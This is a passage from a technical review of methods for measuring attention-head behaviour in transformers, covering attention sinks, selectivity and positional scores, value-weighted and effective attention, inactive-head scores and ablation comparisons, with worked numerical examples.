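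Gu and colleagues found that sinks mostly persisted on random tokens, and that the share of sink heads hardly varied across 17 kinds of ordinary text. That is a useful starting expectation, but individual heads could change a great deal while the overall share stays constant. Models rarely see anything like shuffled text in training, so a head may behave oddly on it for reasons unrelated to the question.

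Vig and colleagues' protein control shuffles the weights within each row. It does not require another run, but it cannot test a difference in entropy because shuffling leaves entropy unchanged.

Uniform attention can also serve as the baseline. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, defines the selectivity of a head for a set of target positions as

selectivity = attention to the targets / (1 / (T − k))

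where T is the number of tokens and k the number of targets. A head that gives the correct token 0.12 of its attention in a 256-token text has a selectivity of about 31, even if the other 0.88 goes to the first token. Selectivity can therefore reveal a response to content that the boundary share would obscure.

However, an analyst who considers only each head's strongest pattern can miss the heads of interest. One of Xu's procedures labels each head with the pattern for which it is most selective, provided that the selectivity is at least 30. The head just described would be labeled a first-token head, with a selectivity of 224. In the three models of about a billion active parameters that Xu tested, between 54% and 78% of heads received this label, crowding out the heads of interest. Xu recommends measuring every head's selectivity for the pattern in question, even if another pattern is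 stronger. One head in Pythia 410M, for example, had a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, which means attending to whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared.

These values do not quite fit the formula, which cannot give more than 255 for the 256-token sequences in the induction test. Xu reports a selectivity of nearly 100 million for one head that attends to the previous token. Such figures are possible only if the denominator is the head's measured attention to other positions, which is how the paper calculates selectivity for its smallest model. That ratio grows without limit as attention to the other positions approaches zero, so we can learn very little about how a head behaves from the difference between a thousand and a million.

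To estimate how much selectivity arises by chance, Xu also measures it for random positions, with 500 draws per model. A selectivity of 2 was above the 99th percentile of this baseline in every model tested. The draws exclude special tokens, which is sensible because a few random targets on a sink would raise the baseline and could hide weaker responses.

### Moving the content

A more direct test is to move part of the text and see whether the attention moves with it. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines two extremes. A head acts positionally on an input if the score before the softmax depends only on where a token is, and symbolically if it depends only on which token it is.

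To measure this in real models, they divide the input into blocks and calculate the average attention that the last token gives to each block. They then swap blocks i and j and run the model again. Let v be the pair of averages at the two locations before the swap, v′ the pair at the same locations afterwards, and v* the original pair in reverse order. With cos for cosine similarity, the two scores are

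positional score = Σ α · cos(v′, v)

symbolic score = Σ α · cos(v′, v*)

The sums run over all the swaps. The weights α add up to one and are larger for swaps between blocks that received very different amounts of attention, because swapping two equally attended blocks reveals little.

Suppose the two blocks receive average attention of 0.03 and 0.01. If these values stay at the same locations after the swap, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.6. If they move with their blocks, the scores are reversed. The lower score is always above zero because attention weights are all positive, and its size depends on the ratio between the averages. It is 0.6 for a ratio of three to one and would be 0.2 for ten to one. An analyst therefore needs to know how unequal the blocks were before treating a symbolic score of 0.6 as evidence of partly symbolic behaviour.

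Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head's scores can be nearly independent of both token and position only if its attention is nearly uniform. The variance of the scores across tokens cannot exceed the average squared change in score when a different token occupies the same position, plus the average squared change when the same token moves to a different position. Any token and position can be turned into any other pair by changing the token and then moving it, so if neither step changes the score much, all the scores must be similar.

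In tests of Gemma 2 2B on lists of 256 facts such as "Alice likes the color Red", each followed by a question about one person, early heads tended to be positional and later ones symbolic. The scores also depended on which fact the question asked about. Most heads acted symbolically when it was the first fact, but this gradually reversed as it moved towards the end of the list. The scores therefore describe a head's behaviour on particular inputs, so a single prompt is not enough to classify it.

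The method does not detect when a head attends mainly to boundary tokens, because cosine similarity ignores the total amount of attention and the swaps involve only the listed facts, not the tokens at the start of the prompt. A head that gives BOS 99% of its attention could score as strongly symbolic because of the remaining 1%, or high on both measures if that 1% is evenly spread. The boundary share therefore has to be reported with the result again here. In deeper layers, moving a block also changes the vectors of the tokens in and around it, so the head does not receive exactly the same inputs in a new order.

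A smaller version of the test works for sentences. In "The baker baked a cake", the object comes right before the end of the sentence, so position could explain Ramezani and colleagues' result for objects. "Yesterday the baker baked a cake" and "The baker baked a cake yesterday" contain the same words, but only the first keeps the object next to the end. If a head attends much less to "cake" in the second sentence, it is probably responding to position.

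### Average product correction

Some analyses care about pairs of tokens and not about the total attention each token receives. Biologists have the same problem when they look for amino acids that touch in a folded protein, because some positions appear to be linked to everything. Their standard remedy is the average product correction:

F_ij(corrected) = F_ij − F_i F_j / F

where F_i is the sum of row i, F_j the sum of column j and F the sum of the whole matrix. The subtracted term is the value one would expect if the strength of a link depended only on how active each of the two positions is in general.

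In an unaltered attention matrix, every row sums to 1 and the whole matrix sums to n, so the correction simply subtracts the mean of each column. Take a four-token input in which every token attends mostly to [CLS], but "sleep" also attends to its subject, "cats":

| Attending token | [CLS] | cats | sleep | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| cats | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
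| sleep | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| [SEP] | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The column means are 0.55, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.20. Subtracting them gives:

| Attending token | [CLS] | cats | sleep | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| cats | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| sleep | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| [SEP] | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The link from "sleep" to "cats" was half as strong as the [CLS] stripe, but it is now the largest entry. If all four rows had been identical, every entry would be zero.

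In *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) applied the correction to every head of several protein models. They then trained a logistic regression on just 20 proteins to combine the corrected maps into a prediction of which amino acids touch. For pairs at least 24 positions apart, they scored as many top predictions per protein as the protein had amino acids. Their best model got 41.1% of these right, compared with 39.3% for Gremlin, an established method that needs a set of related proteins as input. So the corrected attention maps contain a lot of structural information.

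Contact is mutual, so Rao and colleagues made each map symmetric before correcting it. Adding the matrix to its mirror image turns a strong vertical stripe into a cross, which the correction only partly removes. If all four rows in the example were 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, the symmetric map would still have a corrected value of 0.105 between [CLS] and each word, despite no specific link between them. Special tokens could not cause this problem in Rao and colleagues' maps, where every row and column stands for an amino acid. An analyst working with BERT would do better to remove the special tokens first, or to correct the map before making it symmetric.

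The correction removes informative stripes along with uninformative ones. If every token attends to "not" because the sentence is negated, the column for "not" disappears just as the one for [CLS] does. The correction also removes any difference in boundary share between two classes, so it is suited to studying which token attends to which, but not how much attention a token receives overall.

### The sieve bias score

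Instead of removing attention to special tokens, Pande and colleagues treat it as one of several roles that a head can have. For each role, they define a "sieve", the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to. The delimiter sieve contains [CLS] and [SEP]. The local sieve contains the token itself and two neighbours on each side, the syntactic sieve contains grammatically related words, and the block sieve contains the tokens of the same sentence. The ratio they test is the sieve bias score, which for one attending token is

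β = (average weight on the sieve) / (average weight on all tokens)

The weights in a row sum to one, so the denominator is always 1/n. A head with no preference scores 1 for every role. For N inputs, the test statistic is

z = (mean(β) − τ) / (SD(β) / √N)

where τ is the threshold of 3. A head receives the role if it passes a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Pande and colleagues tested each role separately, so a head could have several. A head like BERT's object–verb head, 8-10, could be labeled as both an object–verb head and a delimiter head, whereas a rule that discards delimiter heads would discard it. Only about 9% of heads had no role, and delimiter heads were so common that they overlapped with all the other roles. The exceptions were in the first layer, which had very few delimiter heads, and in the last three layers, where attending to delimiters was often a head's only role.

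However, local and syntactic scores had rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.85, so a head labelled "syntactic" may only be attending to neighbouring tokens.

The score cannot exceed n divided by the size of the sieve, so its upper limit also differs between roles. In a 12-token sentence, the delimiter score can reach 6, but the local score for a token in the middle of the sentence can reach only 2.4. Even a head that attended only to the five local tokens would score below 3 there, so local heads are harder to identify than delimiter heads in short inputs.

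Pande and colleagues introduced the test because they found that a few extreme inputs could push a head's average score above 3. The test only partly solves this problem because it still concerns the mean. Extreme values also raise the standard deviation, but with 1,000 inputs the standard error is only about a thirtieth of the standard deviation. A median, or the percentage of inputs scoring above 3, would better show how consistently a head performs its role.

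### Choosing a cut-off

Calling a head "degenerate" or a "sink head" requires a cut-off on a continuous share of attention. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best one. They chose 0.3 because it was reasonably strict and the results varied relatively little with sequence length. That cut-off would be useless for short inputs. In a nine-token sequence, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the tokens the causal mask allows gives the first token 0.31 on average, so it would count as a sink head.

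Researchers can also reuse a conventional threshold in settings where the number means something else. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) adopts 0.3 for Mamba, a type of model without softmax attention, by reconstructing a matrix that plays a similar role. The rows of that matrix need not sum to one, so a value of 0.3 does not mean 30% of the total. Pande and colleagues chose their threshold of 3 by rounding up the average score across all heads, roles and inputs, which was about 2.8, so another model or set of tasks could have led to a different threshold.

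An analyst who chooses the cut-off after seeing the results can unintentionally pick a value that keeps the interesting heads and excludes the inconvenient ones. Fixing the cut-off beforehand prevents this, and repeating the analysis with other values shows how much the results depend on it. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) repeats its main comparisons with cut-offs of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and finds the same trends each time.

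The outcome is sometimes less stable. When Xu lowered the selectivity threshold for induction heads from 50 to 30, the same four heads passed in OLMoE, one of the larger models. In Pythia 1B, the number rose from three to six, and at a threshold of 10 it reached 11. A statement about "the induction heads" is therefore fairly safe for OLMoE, but for Pythia 1B it depends on the threshold. In such cases, plotting every head's score is more informative than sorting the heads into two groups. For boundary heads, the analyst can plot each head's post-renormalisation class difference against its boundary share, and readers can apply their own cut-off.

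## Measuring what a head adds to the representation

The checks so far use only the attention matrix A. A head's output, y_i = Σ_j A_ij f(x_j), also depends on the vectors f(x_j), which tend to have very small norms for attention sinks. A head can therefore put nearly all its weight on boundary tokens while much of its output still comes from content tokens.

### Weight times vector

In class A of the worked example, the head gives 0.96 of its attention weight to the boundary tokens and 0.04 to the content tokens. Suppose the boundary tokens' vectors have a length of 0.1 and the content tokens' vectors have a length of 3. The boundary tokens then contribute at most 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.096, and the content tokens contribute at most 0.04 × 3 = 0.12.

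The content reaches 0.12 only if all ten vectors point the same way. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Contribution Weights* found an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 between the vectors of tokens after the first. The average of ten vectors of length 3 with that similarity has length 1.6, so the content would contribute about 0.063, less than the boundary.

The sum of the separate lengths, Σ_j A_ij ‖f(x_j)‖, is still a useful upper limit on the length of the output. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses it to support the no-op account in diffusion language models.

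When the boundary vectors are negligible, the output is approximately

y_i ≈ c · Σ_j (A_ij / c) f(x_j)

where the sum runs over the content tokens and c is the content share. The sum is what the head would produce with renormalised weights, and c scales it up or down. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this form for a sink on the first token and describes c as an implicit gate.

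In the worked example, c rises from 0.04 in class A to 0.06 in class B, so the content part of the output becomes 50% longer. Renormalising hid the fact that the head adds more in class B. The increase may still be too small to matter. The content part grows by only about 0.03, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues report an average length of about 20 for the token vectors entering BERT's layers.

Some sinks have large vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a sink can dominate a head's output at many positions, and calls only these sinks "computationally active". An analyst therefore has to measure the vectors before calling a head inactive.

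### The norm-based analysis of BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring value-weighted attention as the norm, or length, of the weighted vector, ‖A_ij f(x_j)‖. They applied this measure to BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. The attention weights were concentrated, as usual, on [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas, but the norms for these tokens were generally small, so the tokens contributed little.

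The weights and vector lengths partly cancelled each other out. Over all heads, the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its vector was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for other tokens. Within one head, a given [SEP] has the same vector length in every row, so the correlation must come mainly from differences between heads, layers and passages. Heads that attend heavily to [SEP] tend to give it a short vector. This supports the no-op hypothesis more directly than small gradients do, because vector length measures what the head reads from [SEP].

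BERT also shortens the vectors of common words. A word's frequency rank, where 1 is the most common, had a correlation of 0.75 with its average vector length and 0.06 with its average attention weight. The correlation with vector length was still 0.69 when special tokens, full stops and commas were excluded.

Value-weighting matters most when an analyst compares boundary tokens with content tokens. Among content tokens, the correction may be modest. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* measured value vectors in generative models and found that, apart from the first token, their lengths varied little within a head. This is compatible with a strong rank correlation, which depends on the order of the lengths and not on how far apart they are.

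Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the method against word alignments marked by people. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to predict which German word corresponds to each English word. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard alignment program. Much of the improvement came from the end-of-sentence token, which often received a large weight but had a short vector.

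### Contributions that cancel

A norm is always positive, so value-weighted attention cannot show that two contributions point in opposite directions. *Contribution Weights* adds direction to the measure:

w_ij = A_ij · (‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖y_i‖) · cos(f(x_j), y_i)

For one head, each row of w_ij sums to one. A negative value means that the token's vector opposes the head's output. The paper also has a version that compares each vector with the combined output of all heads in the layer, to account for cancellation between heads.

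To compare the measures, the paper removed the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens in four language models and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Contribution weights identified important tokens best, followed by the two value-weighted measures and then raw attention. The main test never removed sink tokens, so it mostly shows how well the measures rank content tokens.

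In the paper's regressions on Llama 3.1 8B, attention weight times relative vector length explained only 16% of the variance in the first token's contribution, compared with 58% for later tokens. Relative length times direction, without the attention weight, explained 73% for the first token. Value-weighted attention is therefore a rough guide to the sink's effect, even though it corrects the most obvious error in the weights.

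The first token's vector also tends to point away from the others, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2. For a sink with weight s, the paper approximates the length of the head's output by

‖y‖² ≈ s²‖u‖² + 2s(1 − s)γ + (1 − s)²κ²

where u is the sink's vector, κ the average length of the other vectors and γ the average dot product between u and the others. Suppose that u has length 1, κ is 3 and the cosine is −0.2. The output is then shortest, at 0.88, when s is 0.86, and grows to 1 when s is 1. The head with the highest boundary share is not always the one that adds least.

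This minimum does not require the vectors to be opposed, although the paper attributes it to their opposition. The formula has its minimum below s = 1 whenever γ is less than ‖u‖². If the vectors had the same lengths but were at right angles, the minimum would be at s = 0.90. If u had a length of only 0.1, as in the first example, the minimum would be at 0.99 and would hardly matter.

Gradually shrinking the sink's vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B made the model's predictions steadily worse. The paper concludes that sinks actively suppress information by cancelling the accumulated effect of many small weights. The model clearly uses something the sink contributes, but in Llama the vector of BOS is the same for every text, so later layers may simply have adapted to a roughly constant addition.

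### Constant and varying contributions

A head can add a long vector to every token and still tell later layers almost nothing about the input, if the vector is always the same. It then works like a bias. To separate this part, the analyst runs the head on many inputs, averages its output and subtracts the average:

y = ȳ + (y − ȳ)

The average squared length of y equals the squared length of ȳ plus the average squared length of y − ȳ. Dividing the second term by the total gives the fraction of the head's output that varies with the input. Since tokens at different positions can receive different outputs, the average should cover only comparable rows, such as the [CLS] row of each input.

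For a boundary head, the varying part has a simple structure. Suppose that all boundary tokens have the same vector u in every input. Let m be the average vector of the content tokens and d_j the difference between m and token j's vector, so that f(x_j) = m + d_j. The head's output is

y = s u + c m + Σ_j A_ij d_j

with the sum over content tokens. Because s = 1 − c, subtracting the average output leaves

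y − ȳ = (c − c̄)(m − u) + (Σ_j A_ij d_j − its average)

where c̄ is the average content share. The first term moves the output along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends only on how much attention the content receives. The second depends on which content tokens receive it. An analyst who finds only the first kind of variation can say that the head passes on its content share, which may reflect no more than sentence length.

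Suppose u and m are at right angles, with lengths 2 and 1.3. In the worked example, the boundary tokens then contribute a vector of length 1.92 in class A and 1.88 in class B. The head would look very active under value-weighted attention, but the change in content share between the classes moves its output by only 0.02 × 2.4, or about 0.05. An analyst who ranked heads by average output length could place this one near the top almost entirely because of the boundary tokens' nearly constant contribution.

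The value bias in the transformation f adds another constant vector to the output of each BERT head. Each row of attention weights sums to one, so this vector is the same wherever the head attends. The norm-based analysis divides it among the tokens in proportion to their weights. Subtracting the average output removes this constant.

The split depends on the choice of inputs. If every class A sentence ends in a question mark and every class B sentence in a full stop, the closing punctuation's vector differs between the classes and counts as varying. A contribution that is constant across Wikipedia passages might change on computer code. In BERT, u can also vary because [CLS] gathers information from the text, so an analyst has to check that the boundary vectors are constant before applying the formula.

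### Value-weighted attention in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, used value-weighted attention to sort heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They wanted to know how the model selects the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. They first converted each component's output into its direct effect on the scores of the letters A to D, then subtracted the average over the four to remove any contribution that raises all four scores equally. Just 45 components, including 32 attention heads, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect on the correct letter.

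They then plotted each head's attention from the final token, multiplied by the length of the value vectors. The plots suggested four rough groups. "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer, "uniform" heads to all four letters about equally, and "single letter" heads mostly to one letter whatever the answer is. "Amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen information already there. The measure uses the value vector's length before the head's output matrix is applied, and that matrix can stretch or shrink the vector.

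Chinchilla is a causal model, so the vector at the letter A can't contain information about the answers that follow. A head that always attends to A therefore can't identify the right answer by itself, however large its value-weighted attention.

Lieberum and colleagues separated constant from varying parts in the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads, using 1,024 prompts. If q̄ and k̄ are the averages and q′ and k′ the prompt-specific parts, each attention score before the softmax is

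q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′

Only the last two terms can differ between the four letters, and in practice only q′ · k′ contained much information about which letter was correct. The averages probably help the heads find answer letters in general. Similarly, a large constant part of a boundary head's score can keep its attention on [CLS] while a much smaller varying part responds to the text.

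### Effective attention

Another approach removes the part of the attention matrix A that has no effect on the head's output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that different attention weights can produce the same output. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the vectors f(x_j). The head's outputs are then the rows of AT. If a linear combination of the rows of T equals zero, adding its coefficients to a row of A doesn't change the head's output.

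Such combinations must exist when the sequence has more tokens than the head has dimensions. A BERT-base head has 64 dimensions, so with 128 tokens, at least 64 independent combinations of the token vectors add up to zero. Effective attention is what remains of A after subtracting its projection onto these combinations.

Consider a head with one dimension and three tokens, whose values are 0 for [SEP], 1 for "cats" and 2 for "sleep":

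| Weights | [SEP] | cats | sleep | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other weights with the same output | 0.925 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Effective attention | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Effective attention removes [SEP] because its value is zero. It also gives "sleep" twice as much weight as "cats", although the head attended to them equally. The result is the smallest set of weights that would reproduce the output, and it no longer describes how the head divided its attention. Some effective weights can be negative.

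BERT's value vectors are normally linearly independent in sequences of up to 64 tokens, which makes effective attention identical to raw attention. Effective attention would therefore not help with the twelve-token sentences in the worked example, where [SEP] would keep its full weight unless its value vector were exactly zero. Kobayashi and colleagues similarly criticize the method for either cancelling a weight or leaving it unchanged, without considering the vector's norm.

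Brunner and colleagues found that the peak of attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared when they measured effective attention on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. From a single example, they also suggested that effective attention disregards [CLS]. Sun and Marasović (*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, 2021) tested both claims on BERT models fine-tuned for five tasks. They sorted attention maps with a classifier trained on the hand-labelled examples from *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. The share of "vertical" maps, in which most tokens attend to the same few tokens, was lower for effective attention than for standard attention on every task. On a question-answering task, for example, it fell from 27.9% to 5.1%.

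On four of the five tasks, [SEP] and punctuation dominated the last layer's attention from [CLS] much less when it was measured as effective attention instead of standard attention, and nouns, verbs and pronouns received more. Attention to [CLS] hardly changed, whether it came from [CLS] itself or from other tokens. Effective attention therefore gives little weight to [SEP], but the same is not true of [CLS].

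The results on MRPC, one of the five tasks, make the size of the effect uncertain. MRPC inputs average 58 tokens according to Brunner and colleagues, so raw and effective attention should be identical for many of them. Yet the share of vertical maps fell from 31.8% to 13.0%. The calculation may have included padding up to the 128-token limit, which would create removable combinations even in short inputs.

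The result for [CLS] and the norm-based analysis, in which [CLS] contributed little, can both be right despite the apparent contradiction. Effective attention keeps the weight on a vector that is independent of the others, even if that vector is short. The models also differed, since Kobayashi and colleagues used pre-trained BERT, whereas fine-tuning makes the classifier depend on [CLS].

In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) proposed a variant whose rows still sum to one. They argue that its weights are never negative, but in the example above their projection gives 0.76 for [SEP], 0.33 for "cats" and −0.09 for "sleep". The projection also leaves most of the weight on [SEP], which contributes nothing, so it does not solve the problem of special tokens.

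### Twelve scores for inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared scores based on weights, value vectors and outputs by checking which heads a model could do without. They started with six:

| Score | A head counts as inactive if the score is |
|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the rows | Low |
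| Length of the first token's value vector | Low |
| Average length of all value vectors | Low |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Low |
| Average length of the head's output | Low |

Dividing each score by its average over the heads in the same layer gave six more, which adjust for the large differences in typical length between layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a value vector of length 1.0 could be the longest in the first layer but the shortest in the last.

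The scores selected very different heads. On 100 web texts, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each threshold to pick about 10% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Of the heads picked by first-token weight, fewer than 19% were also picked by any one other score, except the layer-adjusted version of first-token weight. Two random selections of 10% would share about 10% of their heads, so a large weight on the first token is a surprisingly weak sign that a head's output is among the smallest.

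They then set the outputs of the selected heads to zero in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, choosing the heads anew for each input. For each model, they recorded the largest share of heads they could switch off while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original:

| Test | First-token weight | Best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 4.6% | 12.2% |
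| PIQA (physical common sense) | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| WinoGrande (interpreting pronouns) | 6.9% | 14.5% |

The right-hand column has an advantage because it uses whichever of 11 scores worked best for each model on that test. But one score, the average length of the output adjusted for the layer, was the best choice on MMLU for eight of the 14 models. In three models for which the paper reports this score separately, it identified an average of 8.6% of heads, compared with 2.6% for first-token weight. Measuring the output after the head's output matrix gave 8.3%, so where the output was measured made little difference on average.

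Some of the gap exists because the first token is not always the main sink. OLMo 2 models often have two sinks, and in Qwen2.5 7B the sink tends to be the second token. In the OLMo 2 model with full chat training, first-token weight identified only 1.5% of heads on MMLU, while the best of the other scores identified 19.5%. Measuring the sinks better might narrow this gap. First-token weight was still the best score for three models, including the largest, Qwen2.5 14B.

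First-token weight was also less stable across datasets. Selecting 15% of the heads in the same OLMo model required a first-token threshold of 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. The thresholds for layer-adjusted output length were between 0.435 and 0.473. The MMLU prompts contained five worked examples and were about 3,000 tokens long, so attention could be spread over many more tokens than in the PIQA prompts, which had no examples.

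These results also show that few sink heads can be removed together. Gu and colleagues counted 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B as having a sink, but in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, only 17% of heads could be switched off without a noticeable loss on MMLU, even when the best score was used to choose them. The tests used different inputs and the removable share depends on the task, but most heads with a sink evidently add something at least some of the time. Measuring output length alone cannot establish whether what a head adds is constant or varies with the input.

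### Marginal attention

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, summarise value-weighted attention across a whole model. For each head and each token j, their marginal attention is

m_j = (1/n) Σ_i A_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

which is the average weight on the token multiplied by the length of its vector. Adding m_j over all heads gives a profile of the tokens in a text. Adding it over all tokens gives each head's total, which the paper expresses as a share of the model's total.

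The token profiles were very similar across 67 language models, from 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. On average, a model's profile of a document had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models for that document, compared with 0.02 for a different document. The comparison first removed the average effect of position, so a shared preference for the first token could not produce this agreement. Leaving out punctuation and spaces raised the agreement slightly. The profiles may therefore largely match on which parts of a text matter even when the models' attention sinks are in different places.

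Maiorca and colleagues tested whether the measure reflects influence on the output by comparing it with the model's Jacobian, which describes how small changes to each input token would change the predictions. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, the average rank correlation was 0.635, or 0.534 without vector length. Value-weighting therefore helps, but plain attention weights already carry much of the information when averaged over every head, although little can be inferred from that average about any single head.

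The measure adds the lengths of the heads' contributions, so it would overstate a token's influence if heads often cancelled each other out. In four trained models, the combined effect was at most 17% smaller than if the heads' effects had all been at right angles. Cancellation therefore seems limited overall, although two particular heads could still oppose each other strongly.

Each head's share of the total is very stable across documents. A model's head profile on one document had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with its average profile over other documents. This makes the share a useful baseline for comparing two classes of text, since an unusual change would stand out. But it also means that the share mostly describes the head, not the text. The share doesn't establish that the head is important for a given purpose. When Maiorca and colleagues used head shares from ordinary reading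 to decide how much stored context each head should keep, the models did worse than with a method that sets these amounts separately for each document.

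## Removing or altering a head to test its role

Researchers test whether a head matters to the model's answer by altering the head while the model runs and measuring how the predictions change. This is called ablation. Different kinds of ablation remove different things, and they can give opposite results for a head that attends to special tokens.

### What each intervention removes

Let y be a head's normal output at some token, ȳ its average over a reference set of inputs, and Ā the head's average attention matrix.

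| Intervention | Output after the change | What the head loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Everything it adds |
| Mean ablation | ȳ | Variation between inputs |
| Resample ablation | y from another input | The link between its output and this input |
| Average attention matrix | Σ_j Ā_ij f(x_j) | The ability to attend differently to different inputs |
| Blocking a set of tokens | Σ A_ij f(x_j) over the other tokens, rescaled | Whatever it read from the blocked tokens |

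Zero ablation is the simplest method, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used it to compare their twelve scores for inactive heads. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be zero. Mean ablation keeps the head's typical output and removes only departures from it. If only the attention matrix is replaced with an average, the output still varies, because the vectors f(x_j) come from the current input.

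Papers do not use these names consistently. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes "mean-ablating" heads, but the procedure replaces their attention with uniform weights over all visible tokens. Uniform weights would raise the content share from 0.04 to 0.83 in class A of the worked example. The head would then add far more content than usual, which is nearly the opposite of removing it.

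### The gap between zero and mean ablation

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both the constant and the varying part of a head's output, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. The difference between their effects therefore reflects what the model loses without the constant part.

Suppose that the loss rises with the squared length of the change in the head's output, a rough approximation that is best for small changes. Then

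damage from zero ablation ∝ ‖ȳ‖² + average of ‖y − ȳ‖²

damage from mean ablation ∝ average of ‖y − ȳ‖²

In the worked example, the boundary vector has length 2 and the average content vector, at right angles to it, has length 1.3. The average output has length 1.90, and each class departs from it by only 0.024, so zero ablation would do more than 6,000 times as much damage as mean ablation. Real models are not this regular, but an analyst who used only zero ablation could easily conclude that the head has an important role in processing content, because its entropy difference is highly significant and removing it hurts the model, even though a fixed vector could do the same job.

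Large language models contain such constants. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few extremely large entries in the vectors of certain tokens, which attract attention and in effect add a fixed bias to the attention output. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), setting these entries to zero severely degrades a model, but replacing them with their averages does little harm. A version of GPT-2 trained with an extra learned key and value in its attention layers performed equally well without developing the large entries. An explicit bias can therefore serve the same function as the constant that zeroing removes and averaging preserves.

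Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found a similar gap for registers, extra tokens that image models use as working space. They replaced the registers' vectors after every layer and trained a classifier on the resulting [CLS] vector. In the small DINOv3 model, replacing them with zeros cut accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%, but accuracy was 62.1% with average vectors and 62.0% with registers from other images. Accuracy therefore depended on having register-like vectors, but not on the information from that particular image.

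Replacing [CLS] itself with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as zeroing it. Parodi and colleagues conclude that the content of [CLS] is specific to the image. That is surely true, but the result was almost inevitable because the classifier had no other source of information. The importance of a special token can also depend on which output is measured. Zeroing [CLS] in DINOv3 made no difference to segmentation, which uses the vectors of the image patches.

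Heads that respond to content should show a much smaller gap between zero and mean ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads that Llama 3.1 8B relies on for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Zero-ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6%. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the part of the heads' output that varies.

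Mean ablation works only if the head's average output is plausible for the input being tested. *Thinking Sparks!* describes a pilot on competition mathematics in which mean-ablating either of two sets of five heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the test could not distinguish the sets. The prompts differed widely in length and in how far the reasoning had progressed, which made it hard to find a suitable reference set. For sentences, the reference inputs should have the same length as the test input, or the replacement can introduce a difference between the classes.

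### Replacing attention with its average

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) asked how much encoders need attention that depends on the input. Their method, PAPA, averages each head's attention matrix over many unlabelled texts and uses this fixed matrix for every input. They applied it to the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its vectors for six language tasks.

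Replacing every attention matrix with a fixed one lowered performance by 8% on average. Replacing half of the matrices usually made little difference and sometimes helped. To choose which half, Hassid and colleagues trained a weight for each head that mixed its normal matrix with the fixed one, then replaced the matrices of the heads that relied least on the normal one. Performance fell more in better models, which suggests they make more use of input-dependent attention.

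For RoBERTa-base, the results also allow a comparison with setting all heads to zero:

| Task | Normal attention | Average matrices | All heads zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
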